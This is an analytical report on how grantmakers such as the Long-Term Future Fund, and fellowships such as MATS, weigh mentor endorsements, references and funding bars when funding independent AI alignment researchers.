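# Mentor endorsement as a credential in funding independent alignment researchers

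## Who funds independent alignment researchers, and what a mentor's endorsement is

Independent alignment researchers work on making AI systems safe without being employed by an AI company, a university or a research institute. They live largely on small grants, which often last a few months. Funders cannot judge every technical proposal themselves, so they ask for references, which are judgements from people who know the applicant or the work. An endorsement is a favourable reference from an established researcher, usually one who has supervised the applicant. The researcher who gives it is the applicant's sponsor.

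Suppose two applicants of equal ability each ask for six months of pay. One has just spent a summer with a well-known researcher and wants to continue that researcher's agenda, the connected set of problems and methods the researcher pursues. The mentor has written a warm reference. The other applicant, the originator, works alone and proposes a direction that no established researcher leads. The two would do equally good work, but the funder can't know that and has more evidence about the mentor's student. A funder who backs the student and turns the originator down may have judged the evidence sensibly, or may have paid once more to extend an agenda that people were already working on. Does relying on endorsements select better researchers, or mostly researchers whose plans resemble their mentors'?

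### What a grant pays for

Grants to independent alignment researchers mostly pay for their time. The best-documented funder of this work was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose part-time managers gave away donors' money in small grants. The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists hundreds of them. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for six months of independent work on formal approaches to alignment. Jeremy Gillen received $40,000, also for six months, to continue research begun at MATS (then called SERI MATS), a fellowship that places newcomers with established researchers. John Wentworth, a mentor in that programme, received $180,000 for a year. Smaller grants included $4,400 for someone to study a branch of alignment theory before a fellowship started, and $11,300 for computing costs on a single interpretability project.

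Oliver Habryka, one of the fund managers, wrote in the same report that he set stipends at 30 per cent below what the person would earn in industry. He wanted them high enough that talented people would not simply go to companies, and low enough to put off anyone attracted by the prospect of being paid with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, since they cover their own health insurance and payroll taxes. In the comments under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), the forum version of the report, a reader asked why the fund did not base stipends on academic pay. Another commenter answered that professors are compensated partly in prestige and tenure, while a fund can offer only money.

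A grant also comes without a manager or colleagues. Thomas Larsen, another of the fund's evaluators, urged one successful applicant to try for jobs at safety organisations anyway, because he thought people generally get more done there than alone.

### Why nobody has a settled test of good work

Much alignment research concerns failures that might appear in systems more capable than those researchers can study now. An experiment can show that a method works on today's model without showing whether it will matter later. Experts therefore disagree about finished work as well as plans.

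The LTFF's next payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), describes the fund's support for Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, independent researchers who used sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work at around the same time. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, ranked this line of work, including the independent research, among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety who saw a draft objected strongly that Anthropic's results gave other researchers enough evidence to build on and the independent results did not. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted to lacking the technical expertise to settle it. Both papers were public by then, so Zhang had far more evidence than a fund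 manager has when assessing a four-page proposal with no results.

The fund also could not promise donors that its grants did no harm. Zhang and colleagues report that several fund managers declined to give strong assurances of this when readers asked for them. One of the fund's grants went to a method for steering language models, and the managers worried that better steering might also speed up commercial AI development. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the home page of a new funding platform, says there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling high-quality grants from low-quality ones, and fewer still that applicants cannot game.

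### The funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in AI safety, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* counts more than 570 grants in this area. Wealthy individuals such as Jaan Tallinn have given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pools the rankings of several evaluators. Smaller and more specialised offers include Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which combines grants with office space and computing power and gives preference to people who will come in person to its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own training service, which can be used for experiments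 but not for living costs.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work and that together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Much of the money also depends on how well the AI industry does. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, writes that the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies are exposed to a fall in AI valuations, and suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another large donor, are too.

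Large funders often don't suit an individual who needs six months of rent. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, observes that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. The LTFF did make grants that small. Lundin counts more than 820 LTFF grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average.

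More than half of those grants were made in a little over two years. Bergal and colleagues report 327 between January 2022 and April 2023, and Zhang and colleagues report another 141 in the next eleven months. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while money grew scarcer. The acceptance rate, counting applications rejected without a full review, fell from 37.4 per cent in the period Bergal and colleagues cover to 19.3 per cent in the following eleven months. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its funding bar, the rating above which it made a grant. Bergal estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants made earlier that year. Whether the LTFF rejected an applicant therefore depended partly on when they applied.

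### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

The fund announced its closure on 11 August 2026, and a successor launched the same day, according to *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum. Parikh (2026), the closing fund's lead, gave the reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, speaking for himself and not for every manager.

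One reason was that the field had changed. In 2017 few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several funders ran large programmes. Another was that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them; Habryka, for instance, had started Lightcone Commons. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking suits people who want to develop deep views of their own, because grantmakers spend so little time doing technical work or building organisations. He thought this made it hard for them to build conviction in promising ideas that others overlook or think little of. 80,000 Hours worries that a shortage of grantmaking capacity will delay the new money by years. Parikh thought evaluators' hours were not the main bottleneck, and put more weight on whether people in the field can notice what they are underrating. If he is right, having more staff read more applications would not help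 the originator much.

The remaining reason directly concerns independent researchers. The LTFF had become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) through a merger. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gave July 2025 as the planned date. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh were legally awkward for CEA, and he lists grants to individuals as one awkward kind. Over time he found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what CEA could comfortably handle. He adds that such grants are still within the successor fund's scope and that CEA is working to reduce the friction.

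About $3.7 million remained. The plan gives up to three quarters, roughly $2.8 million, to projects that the LTFF's managers choose, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other quarter, roughly $0.9 million, is a seed grant for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that the LTFF's managers intend to allocate the final balance in a last round in late 2026. It adds that another fund on Giving What We Can's platform, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, is also closing.

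Funders face a problem similar to the one their applicants face. Parikh did not want the new team to inherit the LTFF's name, because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, reasoned the same way and did not extend its favourable assessment of the old fund to the new one. It will look again in early 2027, once there are grants to examine.

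### Four credentials that people run together

A funder who says an applicant "came recommended" may mean that a mentor vouched for them, that they finished a fellowship, that they have published good work, or that somebody at the fund knows them. Often several of these are true at once, and it is easy to mistake evidence from one for evidence from another.

A mentor has watched the applicant work and can tell a funder things that aren't on any application form, such as how much of a joint paper was the applicant's own and what the applicant did when the first experiment failed. A mentor can also judge the proposal, but a mentor who approves one that continues their own agenda is partly approving their own earlier choices.

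A grant of $167,480 in March 2023 shows how the two judgements can differ. Four researchers who had met at MATS wanted to extend *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on finding a direction inside a language model that corresponds to whether a statement is true. Larsen, who evaluated the application, thought this research direction would not contribute much to a full solution and called the team's specific ideas reasonable but not amazing. None of the four had an established research record, but Larsen wrote that strong references from Burns and Wentworth made him "a lot more excited about the project". In the reasoning that Bergal and colleagues published, the references raised Larsen's estimate of the team, but he remained lukewarm about the research direction. It probably helped that Burns had co-written the paper the team meant to build on.

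Completing a fellowship is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone was admitted and stayed to the end. Admission is informative when places are scarce, and Parikh noted in the 2023 report that MATS had many more qualified applicants than places. But everyone in a cohort finishes with the same line on their CV, however strong they are. When Joseph Bloom applied for what became a $50,000 grant, Larsen noted that, according to a reference, Bloom had been among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers. A completed fellowship is also little evidence of a proposal's quality, unless the proposal grows out of work done there. Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 to start an interpretability organisation, chiefly because of research done with Matthew Watkins at MATS. The pair had discovered odd strings of text that language models handle strangely, and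 the fund manager could examine that discovery directly.

Published work is the one credential a stranger can inspect without trusting anyone, and it can outweigh a funder's doubts about a research direction. Habryka strongly disagreed with the research directions Alexander Turner kept choosing, but still recommended $220,000 to fund him for another year. He counted the fund's grants to Turner among its best of recent years, because the work was good of its kind and had produced more insight than he expected from an approach he thought likely to fail. He especially wanted to reward someone who had shown him to be partly wrong. The fund had earlier given Turner three smaller grants of about $30,000 each, so it had paid for part of the record that persuaded Habryka.

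Funders also need to be able to evaluate a researcher's record. The LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend for a highly mathematical agenda. Kosoy had published for years, but Habryka, the fund manager, had engaged little with the core of the agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied instead on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions online, and he warned readers not to put much trust in his specific predictions.

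Personal acquaintance is the hardest of the four for outsiders to see. The funder may know the applicant, or may know and trust the applicant's referee. In the write-ups in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the managers openly cite such trust: one grantee had done good past work and "multiple people we trust" had recommended him, while another had made a good impression on an academic the managers trusted. In the comments on the 2023 report, a fund manager wrote that almost all grantees were enmeshed in the same social world of effective altruism and existential risk. A reader of the closing announcement expected many recipients of the LTFF's last money to be friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it. The reader thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it. Through acquaintance, a funder can learn whether someone is honest and keeps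 promises, which matters when nobody supervises the grant, but can learn almost nothing about whether an idea is good. The LTFF did not require acquaintance, and Parikh hoped to preserve a place where people could apply "without needing an introduction".

An originator might have any of these credentials except an endorsement from someone who leads the proposed direction, since nobody does. He or she may have finished a fellowship, published, and met many of the fund managers at conferences. A former mentor can still vouch for the person, but has to judge the proposal as an outsider, much as the fund manager does.

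## How grantmakers use references when they decide

The LTFF usually received references while one fund manager was investigating an application, before that manager had scored it. Their effect depended on what the manager already thought of the proposal and how high the funding bar was that month.

### From application to decision

The fund rejected applications that had little to do with its purpose, such as requests from animal shelters, without a full review. Its acceptance rate for January 2022 to April 2023 was 37.4 per cent, counting these desk rejections. Bergal and colleagues put the rate at 50.0 per cent without them, which implies that about a quarter of applications were desk-rejected. Few of those would have come from alignment researchers, so 50 per cent is the better guide to their chances, although it also covers the fund's other areas, such as biosecurity and forecasting.

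The Long-Term Future Fund assigned each remaining application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost (*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, 2023). The investigator could talk to the applicant, contact referees or ask an outside expert. For the grant to extend *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed.

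The investigator then gave the application a score from −5 to +5. Zero meant the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average score exceeded the bar. Managers scored carefully only when an application was near the bar, because the exact number made no difference to an obvious acceptance or rejection.

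Managers didn't all use the scale the same way. In the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's post, one manager described giving a low positive score to a grant that seemed mildly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such grants a negative score, but offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

Some LTFF managers planned to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a very similar system, with a principal investigator, the same scale and an average score that must exceed a bar "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". The fund favours people with a record of valuable work, but is open to newcomers to AI safety who show "other signals" of promise. It does not define those signals, but a strong reference would be an obvious one.

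### How many people judged an application

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), the fund's managers answered questions from the public and gave different accounts of how many people judged a grant. One manager wrote that a single person evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then checked the result. The reply to a direct question was that two or three people rated each application. A manager added that more people tended to look at applications close to the funding bar and at grants where a mistake would matter more.

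*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) is closer to the single-evaluator account. By default, only one manager looked at an application, and Bergal, as chair, gave it a second look. The accounts are compatible if the "two" includes the chair and a third person joined mainly on close calls. Bergal said the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

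If there is only one investigator, the rest of the fund may not have heard the referee. The chair would see the investigator's summary of what the referee said. When Bergal thought an evaluator was weaker, she didn't know how far to trust their stylised account of the applicant and felt she had to read the whole application herself.

References also had the most influence on applications that got the least discussion, because those applications had fewer scorers. Suppose a glowing reference leads the investigator to raise a score by one point. If the investigator is the only scorer, the average rises by the full point. If two colleagues have also scored the application and the reference doesn't change their scores, the average rises by only a third of a point.

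### Why references were attractive

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants. Bergal writes that it received 878 applications and made 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023. One manager told Zhang's readers that the fund was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of roughly 1.5 full-time staff. Most managers had other jobs and worked for the fund three to ten hours a week.

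If a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, 1.5 staff have 3,000 hours. At the early 2023 rate of 90 applications a month, that is less than three hours per application, including correspondence and meetings. A manager could easily spend that long on one technical paper in an unfamiliar area. Half an hour with someone who has supervised the applicant for three months takes much less time and may tell the manager more. By the summer of 2023, many MATS participants were applying to continue their projects, so plenty of applicants had a recent supervisor the fund could ask.

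Fund managers were short of time partly because of how the fund was staffed. Parikh explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to support, and only a minority of it on grants. These managers knew the field and many of the people in it, but had few hours to assess applicants they didn't know.

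The LTFF could not simply pass applications on to another funder either. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had one person working full time on technical AI safety grants in September 2023. A grantmaker there estimated that only about 10 per cent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. When another funder had already assessed a project, one LTFF manager sometimes used its judgement as a kind of reference. If Open Philanthropy had funded something, this manager spent less time checking it for risks such as reputational harm, and in technical areas might ask for a quick explanation of the decision. Otherwise the manager gave Open Philanthropy's decision little weight, and intended to rely on it even less in future.

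A former manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, thought the fund relied too much on other people's impressions. Managers with little time relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they already knew, or knew of, were much more likely to get money. The fund could easily support effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community concerned with reasoning and AI risk) but was likely to miss promising people outside those circles. The commenter wanted managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal, answering someone else who had suggested putting less weight on expertise, was fairly confident that a lower standard for managers would lead to worse grants, but less sure that the loss in quality would outweigh the gain in speed.

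The former manager had seen the process from inside but gave no figures. But the pool of applicants was already narrow before anyone consulted a referee. In Zhang's thread, a manager roughly estimated that, of about 200 applications, 50 to 60 per cent came from people who had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, 10 to 15 per cent came through programmes such as MATS, and 5 to 10 per cent came through recommendations from experienced members of the community. Even a fund that ignored references would have supported many people its managers knew.

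### What a rising bar does to a reference

Before November 2022, the fund required an average score of about 2.0. It then raised the bar to 2.5, and by August 2023 to 2.9. That summer it also put on hold roughly the lowest 40 per cent of the grants that had cleared the bar, according to Bergal and colleagues. As the bar rose, a good reference could decide the outcome for an applicant who would earlier have received a grant without one.

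In the earlier example, the mentor's student and the originator are equally able. A manager who has seen only a strong proposal should assume its author is somewhat closer to the average applicant than the proposal suggests, because some impressive proposals owe a lot to luck or polish. This correction should be larger when there is less other evidence.

Suppose the average application deserves a score of 1.5 and both proposals look like a 3.5. The manager puts 60 per cent of the weight on the originator's proposal and 40 per cent on the average, which gives 2.7. A reference confirms the good impression of the student, so the manager puts 80 per cent of the weight on the student's proposal, which gives 3.1. Both applicants clear a bar of 2.0 or 2.5, but at 2.9 only the student gets the grant, although the manager thought equally well of both proposals. The numbers are made up, but the mechanism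 doesn't depend on them. The further the bar is above the average, the more evidence of their promise applicants need to clear it.

A reference won't get every applicant funded. If the student's proposal had looked like a 2.5, the same calculation would give 2.3, which was above the funding bar before November 2022 but below it afterwards. So a higher bar makes references matter more for strong applicants and less for middling ones.

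A good argument for being kinder to the originator is that a six-month grant lets the funder find out how good someone is. If the work disappoints, the funder loses the money from one grant, and if it is excellent, the funder can renew. One manager made a similar point in Zhang's thread, saying that the main expected value of many people near the margin came from the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. On this view, uncertainty about a person should sometimes raise their score. It's unclear how far the managers' scores reflected this, especially when money was short and each exploratory grant displaced another.

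The bar peaked around September 2023. By the time Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024, it had fallen back to about its early 2023 level.

### When no manager found the idea convincing

Grantmakers distinguish between the inside view, judging a proposal by its own reasoning, and the outside view, judging it by track record, references and similar cases. LTFF managers often disagreed about how to combine the two. Zhang described cases in which one manager believed, on the inside view, that a project could be enormously important while colleagues thought it was useless. In other cases no manager saw that potential, but the applicant had done useful work before or was endorsed by people who had. Some managers gave this outside-view evidence more weight than others.

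As Zhang describes it, an endorsement carries weight because of the endorser's own record of useful work, so it differs from a character reference. If one manager handled most of the assessment, an applicant with a warm endorsement and an unconvincing proposal might do well or badly depending on which manager received the file. The Turner and Kosoy grants show that such applicants could succeed, since Habryka supported both without being persuaded by the research directions.

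Zhang and colleagues explain that, as a rule of thumb, the fund leaned towards funding when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. They thought individual excitement was better than mild agreement at identifying the few grants that would matter a great deal. A $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites and other infrastructure for the field, was a harder case because the principal investigator strongly supported it but two managers who examined it closely doubted that it met the bar. Habryka was excited, partly because he had heard of many people the group had helped, though no single project in the bundle impressed him much. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

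This rule could help an originator who persuaded one manager. It did less for someone whose only advantage was an endorsement, because by definition no manager was excited about the idea, though one might still be excited about the person.

The lack of a reference could also count against an applicant. Bergal once said that one reason she rejected applications was that the project would be good only if executed exceptionally well, and the applicant had neither a record in the area nor a referee she trusted to be calibrated. A calibrated referee's praise matches how good people turn out to be. This standard is hard for an originator to meet, because their referees may be excellent scientists whom the fund doesn't know. Bergal was less strict with people who wanted to try alignment research after working in another field. She looked at their references alongside their earlier work and academic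 credentials, and gave a lot of weight to the proposal and to her own impression after talking to them.

### What the invented borderline cases show

The LTFF published three sets of invented applications, based on real cases, to show donors what more money would fund. It did not publish the rejected applications themselves. For the August 2023 set, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need before it could support them. He and Zhang picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them to protect the applicants.

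The Long-Term Future Fund's first set has 20 cases in five tiers. The second, from November 2023, has ten applications that the fund narrowly turned down for lack of money. The third, *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024), has nine that it narrowly accepted or rejected. Four of the 39 cases mention a recommendation, a mentor or close senior collaborator, or a research fellowship as part of the applicant's background.

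| Set | Cases in the set | Case with a link to established researchers | Side of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 20 | A "highly-recommended" theoretical computer science PhD graduate, working independently on new failure modes of AI models | Above, even if the fund had only $100,000 for six months |
| August 2023 | (same set) | A recent Master's graduate collaborating with a senior researcher on safety evaluations | Above a bar of 2.5, but unclear at the 2.9 then in force |
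| November 2023 | 10 | A recent Master's graduate with earlier research fellowships, working on how AI models learn social norms | Just below |
| November 2024 | 9 | A study of coalitions in AI governance, with respected policy researchers as mentors | At the bar or just below it, with no verdict given |

The count leaves out three cases in which "fellowship" or "fellow" refers to a paid position rather than a training programme. It also leaves out a junior engineer who wanted to continue alignment research at a notable institution. That case was in the lowest tier of the August 2023 set, below any bar the fund had used until then, so the institution's reputation was evidently not enough.

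The top-tier case is the most interesting for an originator. The applicant works alone on failure modes described as new, and the recommendation seems to be for the person. Nothing in the description suggests that the applicant is continuing a referee's agenda. So the managers could at least imagine a sponsor's endorsement helping someone explore, although they gave no reason for placing this case so high.

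Zhang addresses endorsement more directly in the same post, describing applications from recent graduates of top universities who have some relevant experience but nothing exceptional. In one example, the mentee of a fairly prominent researcher asks for six to twelve months of pay to pursue a project. The mentor is excited about it, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a little below the 2.5 bar and just above the older bar of 2.0, so the mentor's enthusiasm might have been enough in mid-2022 but not a year later. Signs of exceptional talent or a better record could have raised the score.

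Timing also affected the November 2023 rejections. When the fund lowered its bar the following year, Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the rejected applications as grants it would now narrowly accept.

Invented cases show what managers thought was typical, but not how often references changed a decision. Four in 39 is probably an underestimate of how often applicants had such support, because a two-line summary would likely leave references out. The Long-Term Future Fund says its August 2023 descriptions give little information about each applicant's suitability, even though suitability strongly influenced real assessments.

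### Two grants in which other people's judgement counted

Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a Master's degree in computer science at Stanford, with a focus on technical research that could support AI governance. Zhang and colleagues cite in his favour his top marks as an undergraduate, his demanding alignment internships, including one in David Krueger's research group, and his founding of a student alignment group. Some managers doubted his specific research directions but did not treat this as critical, because the grant was meant to develop his skills and career.

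The managers then compared Mukobi with the MATS graduates who were close to the funding bar, and preferred him. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at setting his own direction and motivating himself. They also expected university life to offer more social support than independent research. But he might have less direct mentorship in alignment than someone continuing a MATS project. The outcome was reasonably good. He published several papers, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and graduated early enough not to need all the money.

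Here a supervised placement was one credential among several, and the write-up includes no comments about him from Krueger's group. The comparison with MATS graduates suggests that managers used the fellowship as a benchmark even for people who had not attended it. Managers also valued mentors for the help they could give during the grant. A manager in Zhang's thread considered access to good mentors a plus for junior applicants in AI governance because it made them less likely to become directionless or depressed. An applicant who still works with a mentor can therefore benefit from both the mentor's reference and the prospect of continued supervision.

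In another case, the fund chose its own outside judges. An anonymous researcher who wanted to study the security risks of new biotechnology asked for $17,000 to supplement other funding. Zhang, the primary evaluator, asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked that person's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both approved of the approach and thought the applicant was right for the work. Zhang and colleagues report that Zhang still had to defer to these advisers more than was comfortable, particularly on whether the downside risks were worth taking. Even so, Zhang thought the grant might have been the fund's most valuable in biosecurity that year.

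Such advice avoids one weakness of a mentor's endorsement, because the funder picks the adviser, who need not have a stake in the applicant's plans. But it takes more of the manager's time, and a competent adviser has to exist. Zhang could find two for a biosecurity proposal. For an alignment direction that nobody else works on, a manager might find advisers who can spot errors but nobody who can say with much confidence whether the idea is promising.

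### Funders that require a sponsor and funders that don't

The LTFF could consider applicants without a sponsor. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation that also makes grants, has had a stricter rule. Its page *Grantmaking* says that, because of limited evaluation capacity, it can consider only "researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record". Open Philanthropy funds the programme with a $12 million grant. The programme is for academics and independent researchers, but all four grants on the page went to people at universities.

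A nomination rule means that applicants need a reference before they can apply. The funder saves time reading weak applications, but someone with an excellent proposal and no nominator can't submit it. FAR.AI presented the rule as temporary and promised public calls for proposals soon. Both the restriction and the promise were still on its website in June 2026. The page also still used Open Philanthropy's old name, so the wording may be older than FAR.AI's current practice.

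Coefficient Giving's main programme for individuals, *Career development and transition funding*, does not require a nomination. It asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and, where relevant, academic transcripts, but does not list reference letters. The form has further questions, staff may request more information or hold a short interview, and outside advisers may review an application. An adviser who knows the applicant could therefore act as a referee, perhaps without the applicant's knowledge.

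The programme funds study and career changes more than established research. One of its examples of a suitable applicant is a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a machine learning curriculum alone and try some interpretability projects. This applicant would not need a mentor, but 250 words leave little room to explain an unfamiliar research direction, and evaluators inevitably consider the universities and employers they see in the CV and transcript. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and its own career grants. Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions.

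Individuals can also apply to Coefficient Giving for projects that build up the field. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice for the university's researchers, describes a programme that offers both small grants for individuals and multi-year grants for organisations, with an average of around $300,000. The programme covers training, media, infrastructure and similar work, so a researcher who only wants time to pursue a technical idea would need another funder.

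The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, comes closest to the old arrangement and invites applications from individuals at any time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that an open call finds projects nobody would have thought to request. The fund has a full-time head and planned to hire a full-time colleague, which should leave more time for each application if the number of applications stays manageable. The announcement does not explain how the new team will use references.

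## How a fellowship mentor's approval leads to a grant

For many newcomers to alignment research, a fellowship mentor is the first established researcher who can vouch for them. MATS is a useful example because it has published unusually detailed accounts of its own decisions. A MATS mentor helps decide who gets in, what they work on and whether they continue to the extension phase, which offers selected fellows further months of funded work after the main programme. The same mentor may later act as the fellow's referee.

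### Getting in

MATS chooses mentors before it chooses fellows. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS said it considers how much a mentor's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of the person and the agenda, and how much the field could learn from exploring it. Its budget depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about that season's mentors, so funders were backing the mentors' judgement before anyone had applied to work with them. Prospective mentors also compete for places, and for summer 2025 MATS heard from 115 and ended up with 57.

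In winter 2023–24, MATS selected fellows to each mentor's specifications because it believed that "mentors are the best judge of contributors to their research projects". It accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or about 15 per cent, with rates for individual mentors ranging from 2.6 to 33 per cent. Mentors also set different tests. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him how far they got. David Dalrymple, who favours mathematical approaches to safety, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system and why they liked it.

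Nanda also watches candidates work before making his final choice. That winter 30 people entered his training phase, which ended in a two-week research sprint, and 10 continued, chosen mostly for their work in the sprint. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mathematics mailing list, describes a similar five-week trial for about 32 people. By the time Nanda endorses a fellow for further funding, he has seen much more of their research than an interview would show.

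Mentors can still choose badly by their own standards. MATS gave some applicants a general programming test. Forty per cent of the people it accepted got full marks, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. Two mentors chose a disproportionate number of the accepted applicants with weaker scores. One of these mentors had rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another who came close, and later told MATS that they wished their applicants had more programming experience. A different mentor, who knew at least one applicant personally, scored everybody on a spreadsheet to avoid favouritism, but found that this took a lot of time and had little benefit.

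MATS applicants now apply first to a broad research track and then to streams, each with an agenda led by one or more mentors. According to the winter 2027 edition of MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, mentors and applicants rank each other, and a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer. MATS may also send an applicant's referees a form with its own questions, depending on how the earlier stages go. Applicants therefore need people willing to vouch for them before they have a MATS mentor, although a standard form should make the answers easier to compare than ordinary letters.

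### The project and the plan

In winter 2023–24, mentors most often helped shape their fellows' projects. Some assigned a topic or offered a list. One group at New York University let fellows propose their own projects, as long as they fit a mentor's interests. A mentor who later assesses a project has usually helped design it.

Mentors saw very different amounts of the work. The median fellow told MATS that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the ten-week programme. One mentor read a fellow's updates every day, another knew the project only at a high level, and a third had cut meetings to 20 or 30 minutes a week by the end. All of them could truthfully tell a funder that they had supervised the applicant for ten weeks, so a funder would benefit from asking how closely the mentor followed the work.

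Halfway through the programme, each fellow had to submit a research plan. MATS designed this assignment around the LTFF's application form, and Larsen, the LTFF evaluator, ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions and how much money it had. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans, giving up to 20 points for the account of the risk, 40 for how the research would reduce it and 40 for the planned work. The median score was 76 out of 100. Many fellows reused parts of their plans in applications to the LTFF. At the start, 69 per cent of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82 per cent felt confident.

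The alumni's grades gave MATS an opinion besides the mentor's. They weren't wholly independent, because the graders had come through the same programme and a good mentor would have improved the plan. But a plan that didn't clearly explain why the work mattered could lose up to 40 points, however much the mentor liked its author.

MATS also asked mentors how strongly they believed each fellow should receive further support from MATS or grantmakers. The average answer was 8.1 out of 10, where 5 meant a moderate preference for the fellow to continue. With an average that high, a funder who hears that a mentor is enthusiastic learns only that the fellow is probably typical of the cohort. A lukewarm answer would be more informative, as would a ranking or a comparison with people the funder already knows.

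MATS found that some fellows were reluctant to tell their mentors about problems, because mentors assessed them for progression within the programme and possibly for outside grantmakers. It assigned research managers, who met fellows regularly and kept mentors informed. One mentor liked having a way to learn what the fellow hadn't said directly. This arrangement should make a mentor's endorsement better informed, but it also gives fellows a reason to be guarded with the research manager.

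### When fellows had to find their own money

Fellows who wanted to continue after the main programme used to need an outside grant, usually from the LTFF. The LTFF had also directly funded Alexander Turner and John Wentworth, two of the mentors SERI MATS advertised for summer 2023.

Many of that summer's fellows applied to the LTFF at about the same time, just as it was running short of money and raising its bar. One reader in Zhang's question-and-answer thread quoted the fund's explanation that these applications were "both highly time-sensitive and of higher-than-usual quality". Their quality added to the shortage, because the fund could have turned down a weak batch without asking donors for more money. When nearly everyone in a batch has a mentor's support, the fund can't use that support to decide which of them should get the money.

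The wait was hard on people whose fellowship stipends were about to end. Zhang estimated that the fund's median reply time was about a month and its average two months. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant, not necessarily a MATS fellow, said they had emailed twice in four months without an answer. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought the organization might fund some MATS fellows, but it had no open call for technical safety research at the time.

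The LTFF funded a fair number of them. Zhang and colleagues list $32,650 for Jonathan Ng to spend six more months on a MATS project extending *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, $27,892 for Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski to spend three more months studying how models represent concepts, and $28,325 for Chris Mathwin to spend six months on interpretability. Hoagy Cunningham received $35,923 to write up and continue the sparse autoencoder research that Zhang later praised.

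In the next cohort, 42 of the 63 winter fellows applied to the LTFF for extension money and 30 got it, a success rate of 71 per cent. (MATS describes the 42 as 76 per cent of the cohort, but they are two thirds of it.) The LTFF accepted 23.7 per cent of the applications it fully reviewed between May 2023 and March 2024. The fellows' success rate was about three times as high, though the periods may not match exactly and the fund's figure covers other fields as well as alignment.

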